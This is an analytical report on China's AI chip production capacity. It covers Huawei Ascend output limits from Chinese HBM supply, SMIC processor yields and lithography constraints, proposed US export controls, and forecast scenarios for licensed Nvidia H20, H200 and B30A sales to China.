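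The chip total can also be checked against Huawei's revenue forecast of roughly $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, which was based on orders it had already received. *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a September report from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives prices at the start of the year of about 60,000 yuan for a 950PR card and 90,000 for a 910C. At those prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in the table would cost about $12.5 billion, which exceeds the forecast even before the 950DTs are counted. Large customers may pay less than the quoted prices, or Huawei may have received more orders since the forecast. Otherwise, it will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips.

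### Chinese HBM alone, to 2028

In Epoch AI's median case, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about eight times what it makes with Chinese HBM in 2026. That is only slightly more than its 2026 production using HBM from all sources. The forecast assumes that US controls on HBM stay in place.

Production could stall in 2027. To replace the computing power of the 910Cs, output based on Chinese HBM would have to rise 3.7-fold, from 120,000 to about 450,000 H100e. The wafers available for 2027 chips rise by about the same factor, but Huawei's next chips need more memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB. Huawei plans to double computing speed with each generation, so the 960DT should equal about one H100e and would use 288 GB per H100e,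 compared with 192 GB for the smaller 950DT. Unless yields improve, Chinese HBM would not fully replace the stockpile in 2027.

The 2028 figure also seems to require a much better yield. If Huawei mainly makes 960DTs that year, 1 million H100e would take nearly 290 million GB of memory, about twelve times as much as in 2026. The available wafers increase only about sevenfold, and Huawei gets a smaller share of them. Each wafer would therefore have to supply roughly twice as much usable memory, which means raising the yield from 25% to nearly 50%. If the yield stayed at 25%, Huawei's 2028 output would be closer to half a million H100e.

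Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's, even at the extremes of its intervals, so Huawei should produce less than 5 million H100e using Chinese HBM in 2028. It splits the median ratio into two parts, how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's | 73 | 11 |
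| Nvidia's computing power per GB ÷ Huawei's | 2.7 | 9 |
| Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's | nearly 200 | about 100 |

China's memory makers close most of the gap in memory, but Nvidia's faster processors offset much of the gain. By 2028, extra HBM adds much less computing power for Huawei than the same amount would for Nvidia.

Whether CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM depends on the Chinese government as much as on engineering. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and earns CXMT higher margins. In the first quarter of 2026 its operating margin was about 70%, almost entirely from ordinary memory. The prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues already assume that Beijing will press CXMT to make more HBM, so state pressure is not a reason to expect a faster increase than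 they forecast.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure of 80,000 chips with HBM smuggled in 2026 is speculative. It treats unexplained revenue at two distributors as proceeds from smuggling, converts that revenue to memory at $15 per GB, and assumes Huawei gets 80% of that memory.

That price now looks far too low. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, in which a Shenzhen broker puts an HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. A stack of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, holds 24 to 36 GB, so that works out to $110 to $170 per GB. If the distributors charged close to that, the same revenue would represent only about a tenth as much memory.

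Epoch AI tested a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei would then have about as much usable HBM as Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to take 44% of the world's supply that year. Smugglers would have to divert roughly 40% of the world's HBM. Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible even at $15 per GB, when the HBM would cost over $40 billion. At the broker's price, it would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion.

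Smaller flows of foreign memory may still matter. According to the same report, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. Eight 36 GB stacks would cost about $32,000 at the broker's price. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and it gives no shipment volumes. If it is accurate, Huawei does not expect Chinese HBM to meet its needs in 2027.

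### Chips with ordinary memory

Huawei's other option is the memory it chose for the 950PR. Huawei describes this memory as HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. A published image appears to show the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

The drawback is lower bandwidth. The 950PR moves 1.6 TB of data per second, half as much as the 910C and 40% as much as the 950DT. If a chip had to read 40 GB of parameters to generate each word (an invented figure), a 950PR serving one user at a time could generate at most 40 words per second and a 950DT 100. Bandwidth matters less for processing prompts, so Huawei designed the 950PR for that task and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

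Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, and that China would have no domestic AI chip industry without foreign HBM. Demand for the 950PR, which uses slower memory, suggests they were too pessimistic. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered large numbers of Huawei's AI chips, mainly the 950PR, and DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend line. But the 950PR has the same H100e rating as the 950DT despite its slower memory, so a forecast that expects Huawei to make many more 950PRs will overstate China's capacity to generate text.

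Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but the company could change those plans if the shortage continues. New model designs that need less bandwidth would make such chips more useful, though those designs would also help Nvidia.

Price rises for Huawei's chips suggest a shortage of more than HBM. Huawei raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price of the 950PR also rose by about a third during 2026, compared with roughly a fifth for the 910C. Strong demand for Chinese chips and a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory probably both contributed. The 950DT now costs nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. Compared with Nvidia's $40,000 B300, using Epoch AI's figures for that chip,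 a 950DT at the new price offers about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar and a sixth as much computing power at 4-bit precision.

### A memory breakthrough by 2030

Epoch AI also worked out a deliberately optimistic case, in which Chinese companies reach 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the capacity expected at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its expected 2026 output.

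The calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a future chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI assumes it has eight times the computing speed of the 950, or about 4 H100e, and 384 GB of memory. In this case, Huawei would therefore make 3 to 4.5 million chips containing 1.2 to 1.7 billion GB of HBM.

Several of these assumptions are generous. Citrini's forecast, itself optimistic, puts Chinese capacity at 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030, Tom's Hardware reports. Some of that capacity would belong to newer producers such as Swaysure and JHICC, which would have to learn to make HBM. Epoch AI considers a tenfold increase at CXMT reasonable, which would mean 300,000 HBM wafers a month, half the figure in the optimistic case.

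The estimate depends even more on which chip is assumed. The Ascend 980 would need only 96 GB of memory per H100e, a third as much as the 960DT. If Huawei kept the 960DT's ratio, the same memory supply would support a third as much computing power.

| Assumption changed | Huawei's output in 2030 (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's case) | 12 to 18 |
| 1.41 million memory wafers a month instead of 2 million | 8 to 13 |
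| 300,000 HBM wafers a month instead of 600,000 | 6 to 9 |
| 288 GB of memory per H100e instead of 96 GB | 4 to 6 |
| 1.41 million wafers and 288 GB per H100e | 3 to 4 |

Timing could lower these figures further. Memory from factories that reach full capacity in December 2030 would go into chips finished in 2031, so it would add nothing to 2030 output. The case also assumes that SMIC can make enough logic dies for several million much larger or denser processors, which by then may be harder than supplying the memory.

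Even 12 to 18 million H100e would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. This comparison favours Huawei, because its figure is for 2030. If Nvidia's output kept doubling each year after 2028, it would reach about 400 million H100e in 2030, and Huawei's output would be 3% to 4.5% of that. The gain would still be large for China, since ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms had 2.8 million H100e available in total in early 2026. A memory breakthrough could remove most of the shortage that limits particular Chinese developers without bringing China close to American production.

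### How fast CXMT is progressing

The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic. In *Escape Velocity* (May 2026), it puts China one generation behind in HBM and expects China to make HBM4-class memory by 2028, at which point US controls on memory would no longer hold back Chinese AI. It cites a 20.6-fold rise in CXMT's quarterly revenue between early 2023 and late 2025.

That revenue is weak evidence about HBM. About 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, according to Wang and colleagues, and much of the recent growth came from higher prices. In the first quarter of 2026, the company shipped 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, and its prices rose 57%.

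Futurum also wrote that CXMT was shipping equivalents of HBM3E in 2026, but news from later in the year supports only a weaker claim. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported production in small quantities. On 28 October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and planned to begin limited production within two months. Its sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and one said the memory performed more like HBM3. Meanwhile, Samsung is already selling HBM4.

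The HBM3E yield is mildly encouraging for CXMT. It is about the same as Wang and colleagues modelled for HBM3, which is easier to make, and they expected HBM3E yields to be lower. They also thought CXMT might skip HBM3, which would explain why volumes are still so low without implying that the whole programme is failing.

CXMT's construction speed and rising capacity forecasts are better arguments for optimism than revenue. CXMT builds cleanrooms in about 12 months, compared with 21 to 24 for the rest of the industry, according to Citrini's figures in TweakTown. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's total capacity to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, and nine months later it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI itself infers from Huawei's plans that Chinese memory could fall between HBM3E and HBM4 in performance by the end of 2028, so it disagrees with Futurum mainly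 about how much HBM China can make.

High yield and volume at CXMT would be the clearest evidence that the optimists are right. A yield near 50% before the end of 2027 would exceed what Epoch AI's 2028 figure seems to require, and output of more than 55,000 HBM wafers a month at that date would exceed SemiAnalysis's forecast. If they are right, HBM should also start to make up a substantial share of CXMT's revenue. Teardowns of the 950DT and 960DT could show whether Huawei is using Chinese stacks in chips it sells. A sharp fall in the price of smuggled HBM3E would also suggest they are right, unless smuggling had increased or the worldwide shortage had eased.

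Huawei will present its own HBM design at the ISSCC chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The paper may show how fast the memory is, but a working design would be little evidence of how many stacks CXMT or anyone else can make.

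## Processor manufacturing: yields, process nodes and controls on chipmaking equipment

Memory limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish in 2026, but processors could become the limit before 2030. Huawei plans to put much more logic in each chip while Chinese memory output grows, and both changes increase the number of logic dies it needs from SMIC.

### From wafers to working processors

A factory prints dies in a grid on round silicon wafers 300 mm across and then cuts them apart. Before packaging losses, its output is:

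*processors = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip*

Larger dies reduce output in two ways: fewer fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die, the share of dies that work is:

*yield = exp(−area × defect density)*

Epoch AI applies this reasoning to Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm². It assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies and 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. These results are sensitive to the 70% figure, which is not a reported yield.

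| Assumed yield at 137 mm² | 400 mm² (Ascend 950 die) | 665 mm² (Ascend 910C die) | 800 mm² (near the maximum size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 8% | 5% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 80% | 52% | 34% | 27% |

Published yields do little to narrow this range. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nm was below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, but a yield is hard to interpret without the die size. If 50% referred to dies as large as the 910C's, the same process would yield 66% at 400 mm². The formula also somewhat underestimates the share of usable dies, because designers can often disable a damaged part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip.

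Yield probably explains why the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it follows. Both chips have two logic dies, but Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to about 400 mm². At the 70% assumption, one wafer supplies enough working dies for seven 910Cs (about 5 H100e) or 25 Ascend 950s (nearly 13 H100e).

SMIC may have made few of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C processors. According to Epoch AI, Huawei produced about 600,000 910Bs, with one logic die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each, in 2024 and 2025. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, those chips required about 2.4 million. TSMC made nearly 3 million for Huawei's intermediary, so it could in principle have supplied all of them. The 950 is therefore probably the first large test of SMIC's yields on AI processors.

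### What a yield breakthrough would add

If SMIC halved its defect density, the yield on Ascend 950 dies would rise from 35% to 59%, and the wafers needed for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 would produce 1.8 million. Huawei could not turn the extra processors into 950DTs, because it has no HBM for them. If it found enough ordinary memory to make them all into 950PRs, it would gain about 365,000 H100e, raising its 2026 output by about 40%, to roughly 5% of Nvidia's. The actual gain would be smaller, because ordinary memory is scarce too.

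For chips with HBM, packaging yield matters more than die yield, because each packaging failure also wastes scarce memory. If Huawei cut packaging failures from the 20% that Epoch AI assumes to 5%, it would get 19% more working chips from the same amount of HBM.

Better die yields could also let Huawei pair more logic with each gigabyte of memory. At half the defect density, an 800 mm² die would be as likely to work as a 400 mm² die is now. Doubling the logic per gigabyte would raise Huawei's expected 2028 output from Chinese HBM to nearly 2 million H100e, or about 2% of Nvidia's output. But each chip would take up more than twice as much of a wafer as a 950 does now, so SMIC's wafer output could become the limit.

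### SMIC without extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto a wafer. The most advanced use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which cannot print the finest features in one exposure because their light has a longer wavelength. SMIC therefore splits each fine pattern across several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. The extra steps slow production, raise costs and create more chances for error.

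Node names such as "7 nm" are imprecise, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser than N+3, and N+5 will follow within five years. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's. It does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

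### Huawei's roadmap and the gap per chip

Huawei published a three-year roadmap for its AI chips in September 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025) and has since brought several launch dates forward. It now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei to launch two new AI chips in 2027* (Dunya News, 2026). *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the 960DT launch is nine months earlier than originally planned. Huawei also planned to put the 950DT into its cloud service in August 2026 instead of the fourth quarter, according to *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (TrendForce, 2026).

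| Chip | Date in the 2025 roadmap | Latest date | SMIC process | 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | Early 2026 | N+3 | 2,000 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | August 2026 | N+3 | 2,000 |
| 960DT | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | N+3 | 4,000 |
| 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | N+3 | About twice the earlier plan |
| 970 | Late 2028 | Late 2028 | Probably N+4 | 8,000 |
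| 980 | Not included | 2029 | Unknown | 16,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) |
| 990 | Not included | 2030 | Unknown; first with stacked logic | Unknown |

Nvidia's chips will be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, according to two forecasts. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expected the ratio to grow from about five. Epoch AI expects it to grow from 6.75 to 17.5. Its starting figure is higher because it compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's 950 instead of the faster 910C. The 17.5 matches the ratio between Rubin, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and the 950, at 2,000 trillion.

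The gap widens because Nvidia moves to a new generation, Rubin, while Huawei is still selling the 950. Rubin has about twice the transistor density of the 950 and, if its two main dies are as large as Blackwell's, about twice the silicon area. Together these account for a factor of about four. Another factor of four must come from circuit design, clock speed, power and Nvidia's emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic.

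Huawei's new launch dates make the 17-fold figure too high for most of 2027, at least as a comparison of the best chips on sale. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as a 960DT with twice the 950's speed. The 960PR could narrow the gap further, since Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that its 4-bit speed is double what was expected. If that means 8,000 trillion operations per second, Rubin would be four to five times as fast. But a launch date does not guarantee volume, and Huawei may still be making mostly 950s for much of the year.

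An earlier launch of the 960DT could even reduce the total computing power that Huawei gets from its memory. The chip uses 50% more memory per H100e than the smaller 950DT, so a fixed supply of HBM would yield a third less computing power in 960DTs. It would also yield about a fifth less memory bandwidth, based on the 9.6 TB per second that ServerNews reports for the 960DT.

The 970 raises a similar problem for SMIC. It should be four times as fast as the 950, but the move to N+4 provides only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Without better circuit design, Huawei would need 3.3 times as much silicon in each chip, or nearly seven dies the size of the 950's. Packages that large are hard to assemble, and each failed package wastes more logic and memory. Each wafer would still provide only about 20% more computing power than it does now.

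In Epoch AI's optimistic memory case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. SemiAnalysis's estimate of China's logic capacity in 2026 equals about 3.8 million H100e, so logic output would have to grow roughly three- to fivefold in four years. Denser processes and better designs would reduce the growth needed.

Huawei also tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system links 8,192 chips, for a total of about 4,100 H100e, and the Atlas 960 will link 15,488. Traffic between distant chips has to share connections, so such a system works well only if software keeps most communication local. Larger systems can help China use its chips better, but they don't increase its total computing power.

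### Stacking logic from 2030

Huawei's long-term plan for coping without EUV machines is to stack one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding. Copper pads on the two layers bond directly, allowing far more connections than the solder bumps in most HBM. Some signals then take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die, which saves time and power. Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per unit of footprint and, depending on the voltage setting, either uses 41% less power or runs 13% faster.

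AI processors are much harder to stack than phone chips, partly because they produce more heat: a phone chip uses around 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds. Bonding whole wafers before cutting them also lowers yields, because both layers of each stack have to work. Under the 70% yield assumption, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 12% of stacks made from 400 mm² dies and less than 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Testing dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid much of this loss, though Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on bonding whole wafers.

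China can still import most of the tools for a two-layer stack. Export controls do not cover wafer bonders or the machines that polish the bonding surfaces, but they do cover equipment for filling the vertical connections needed in stacks of three or more layers. Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds pairs of wafers, although memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better.

Huawei aims for a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, and plans its first Ascend chip with stacked logic, the 990, for 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, on a process about twice as dense as SMIC's. Stacking two layers uses twice as much wafer area as one, so it increases the speed of each chip more than the total computing power SMIC can produce.

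### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast

McGuire based the median case on the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumed continued growth. The high case doubles every figure. The table converts both cases to H100e using the chip ratings given earlier.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median: Huawei chips | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Median: computing power (H100e) | 0.30 million | 0.63 million | 1.0 million |
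| Median: share of Nvidia's output | Under 3% | About 2% | About 1% |
| High: Huawei chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| High: computing power (H100e) | 0.61 million | 1.26 million | 2.0 million |
| High: share of Nvidia's output | About 5% | About 4% | About 2% |

Both cases assume that production is half 910Cs and half 950s in 2026, and all 950s in 2027. McGuire projects that Nvidia's production will grow by 50% a year, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to about 10 million in 2027. Huawei's share falls even as its output grows, because Nvidia's chips get faster while Huawei's do not.

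The median for 2026 now looks low, although it was slightly above Huawei's reported plans at the time. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, citing Bloomberg, put those plans at 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models, or about 800,000 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million chips and 880,000 H100e falls between McGuire's two cases. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is nonetheless close to McGuire's high case, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026, while McGuire's figures imply about 30 million.

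For 2027, the median projection is more plausible than the high case. Huawei's expected 2026 output is about 535,000 H100e, excluding the 910C, which depends on stockpiled memory. Huawei would have to nearly double that output to reach the median and nearly quadruple it to reach the high case.

### Tighter equipment controls

The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt US restrictions on chipmaking tools. US companies already cannot service machines in China's advanced factories, but the Dutch lithography company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Allies would have 150 days to align their rules. After that, the United States would claim jurisdiction over foreign tools that use American technology. CNAS (2026) notes, however, that a waiver could give negotiators more time.

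The bill has become weaker since April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and sought a policy of denying servicing licences. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that a later version still requires those licences but drops the policy of denial. The later version also keeps a ban on foreign sales to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC factories that already cannot buy American tools. The effect of its servicing rule would depend on how many licences governments grant.

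Estimates of how soon machines would fail without foreign servicing vary widely. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites experts who expect the tools to stop within one year, but is sceptical. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and could keep working on them for new employers. Spare parts would be harder to find, though unauthorised suppliers exist and the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply some replacement light sources for lithography. Chinese firms can make capable etching and deposition tools but have no adequate replacement for ASML's lithography machines.

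Even a strict law would barely affect chip output in 2027. If Congress passed it at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027. JP Morgan estimates that it takes eight months to turn a wafer into packaged chips, so wafers started in June would become Ascends in early 2028. SMIC also seems to have spare capacity while memory is short. All the Ascend chips expected in 2026 contain only about a fifth as much logic silicon as the 5 million 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate. SMIC's other customers use some of the remaining capacity, but its output could still fall considerably before it limited Ascend production.

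A ban on tool sales to CXMT could matter sooner, because it would affect HBM, the part in shortest supply. If the ban froze CXMT's HBM capacity at about 42,000 wafers a month, the level SemiAnalysis's forecast implies for mid-2027, about 30% fewer wafers would be available for chips finished in 2028. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would then fall from just under 1 million H100e to about 0.7 million. The loss would grow towards 2030 because CXMT could not expand as planned. CXMT could avoid part of the loss by stockpiling tools before the ban or converting lines that make ordinary memory.

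The bill's passage this year looks doubtful. In July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France and four other EU governments oppose the export control bill. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought it might slip to next year. A six-month delay would push most of its effect on chip output into the second half of 2028 or later.

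### A Chinese EUV machine

Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready for production until after 2030. A working machine would let SMIC print finer features with fewer exposures and could eventually remove most of TSMC's twofold density advantage. At the same yield, each wafer would then provide about twice as much computing power.

A single EUV machine that works in a laboratory would change little before 2030. SMIC would need a fleet of reliable machines and a new manufacturing process, and Huawei would have to redesign its chips for that process. A shortage of HBM would also limit the benefit, just as it would limit the benefit of better yields. An early EUV breakthrough would therefore justify raising forecasts for the 2030s much more than those for 2028 or 2029.

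### Beijing's data-centre plan

China is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of them. Domestic companies would supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, according to Fortune (2026). Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) calls the total "peanuts" and points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025.

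At $59 billion a year, the plan is still large compared with Huawei's sales. If half of that went on AI chips (an invented share) and 80% of those were domestic, the network would buy about $24 billion of Chinese chips a year, twice Huawei's forecast revenue from AI processors in 2026. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling the chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China.

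James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, gives 2028 as the target date for the network and warns that chip production could delay it. In 2028, Chinese HBM would be enough for only about 1 million H100e of Ascend chips, though Huawei could make more with ordinary or smuggled memory. While supply is this tight, the 80% requirement mainly moves chips from private companies to state data centres. It would add to China's total only if guaranteed orders led SMIC and CXMT to expand faster than forecasters assume.

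## Licensed sales of Nvidia chips: the H20, H200 and B30A scenarios

Huawei may make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory, which is little more than Nvidia is expected to make in two weeks of 2026. Licensed sales could raise China's computing power much faster than its own factories can, if Washington and Beijing both allow them. In 2026, Beijing's limits mattered more than Washington's decision, although forecasters have mostly focused on Washington.

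### What each chip offers for the money

The debate has mostly been about three Nvidia chips: the weakened H20, the older but full-strength H200, and the B30A, which never went on sale. Press reports described the B30A as having one logic die and four stacks of HBM, half as many of each as the B300, Nvidia's best chip in 2025.

The table compares what $10 billion would buy of each chip. The specifications and prices come mainly from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.

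| | H20 | H200 | B30A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.9 (about 1.2 by 8-bit speed) |
| Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Approximate price in China | $11,500 | $27,000 | $22,500 |
| Chips for $10 billion | 870,000 | 370,000 | 440,000 |
| Computing power for $10 billion (H100e) | 130,000 | 370,000 | 840,000 |
| Memory bandwidth for $10 billion (H100 = 1) | 1,040,000 | 530,000 | 530,000 |

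The B30A would have been by far the best purchase for training, at least for developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic. For generating text, the H20 offers twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H200 or B30A.

The number of chips sold matters as much as which chip is sold. Nvidia made about 1 million H20s in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that IFP cites. Those chips had as much computing power as 150,000 H200s, so a small quota of H200s could add less computing power than unlimited sales of the H20, which is about one seventh as fast.

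Buyers can also make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. IFP estimates that a B30A cluster with the same total speed and bandwidth as a B300 cluster would need twice the networking equipment, 1.1 times the spending on servers and 0.8 times the energy. Servers account for about 71% of a cluster's cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%, so the B30A cluster would cost 24% more. For training at 8-bit precision, an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster. Both premiums are small enough for a government to subsidise.

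### The B30A scenarios

IFP's B30A scenarios compare how much computing power the United States and China would each gain in 2026. They assume that US companies design 26.1 million H100e of chips that year and that Chinese companies make about 0.63 million. They also assume that US buyers get three quarters of the US-designed chips that do not go to China. With no exports or smuggling to China, the United States would therefore gain 19.6 million H100e, about 31 times as much as China.

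Each scenario then adds chips to China's supply. Each chip sold to China means one fewer for other buyers, including those in the US, unless manufacturers can expand production to meet Chinese orders.

| Scenario for 2026 | Chips reaching China (million H100e) | US gain ÷ Chinese gain, supply can expand | US gain ÷ Chinese gain, supply fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
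| No exports, 4% of US chips smuggled | 1.0 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all US companies' planned output | 11.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the last case, China gains about 1.1 times as much as the United States. For the version in which supply can expand, IFP gives 31% instead of 45%. This appears to be China's share after the expansion, since only 45% of planned output reproduces the ratio of 1.6.

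These quantities are assumptions about demand. IFP took the 26% figure from China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. It based the 45% figure on 2024, when several makers of chipmaking tools earned well over 40% of their revenue in China as customers there stockpiled. At $22,500 each, China would buy 2.3 million B30As for about $51 billion in the 26% case and 3.9 million for $88 billion in the middle case.

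IFP's estimate of Chinese production now looks low. Using Epoch AI's later estimates for Nvidia and Huawei with IFP's other assumptions reduces the starting gap from 31 to about 21. The gap in the 26% case falls only from 4.0 to 3.8, because imports would far exceed domestic production under either estimate.

### The Hopper scenarios

IFP published its Hopper scenarios on 7 December 2025, one day before Trump approved the H200. IFP gives the starting advantage as 21 to 49 because the newer Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can calculate with 4-bit numbers.

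The lower figure measures every chip by its 8-bit speed. For the higher figure, IFP triples the value of the US chips that can use 4-bit arithmetic, since a B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. It applies this to 70% of US production, made up of Nvidia's 63% share and about half of Google's output (7%). The US total therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 (70% × 3, plus the remaining 30%), while the Chinese total does not change.

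IFP assumes that China would spend as much on H200s as on B30As but get only 70% as much computing power for its money. It limits Chinese government subsidies to $15 billion and assumes that China would still smuggle some Blackwells. With no limit on quantity, the US advantage would fall to between 4.0 and 1.3 by 8-bit speed, or between 6.7 and 2.1 if US developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. (The report's summary puts the low end at 1.2.)

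At the time, IFP had found no evidence that any developer was training large models at Blackwell's full 4-bit speed. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that did not support 4-bit training. The lower range was therefore the better guide to training in 2026, though the higher one becomes more relevant as developers adopt 4-bit training.

The 8-bit range almost matches the B30A results, so restricting China to the older H200 would protect little of the US lead if Chinese firms could buy as many as they wanted. But Nvidia may not want to make that many H200s. A wafer of Blackwell chips provides more computing power than a wafer of H200s and probably earns a higher margin, so IFP considers extreme sales less likely for the H200 than for the B30A.

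### Three million H200s

In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would add 3 million H100e, which is 3.4 times the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 and more than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese firms could use from all sources early in the year.

McGuire concluded that China could not make as much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That may be too early, because the comparison used the high case for Huawei, 2 million H100e in 2027, while Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to support only about half that in 2028.

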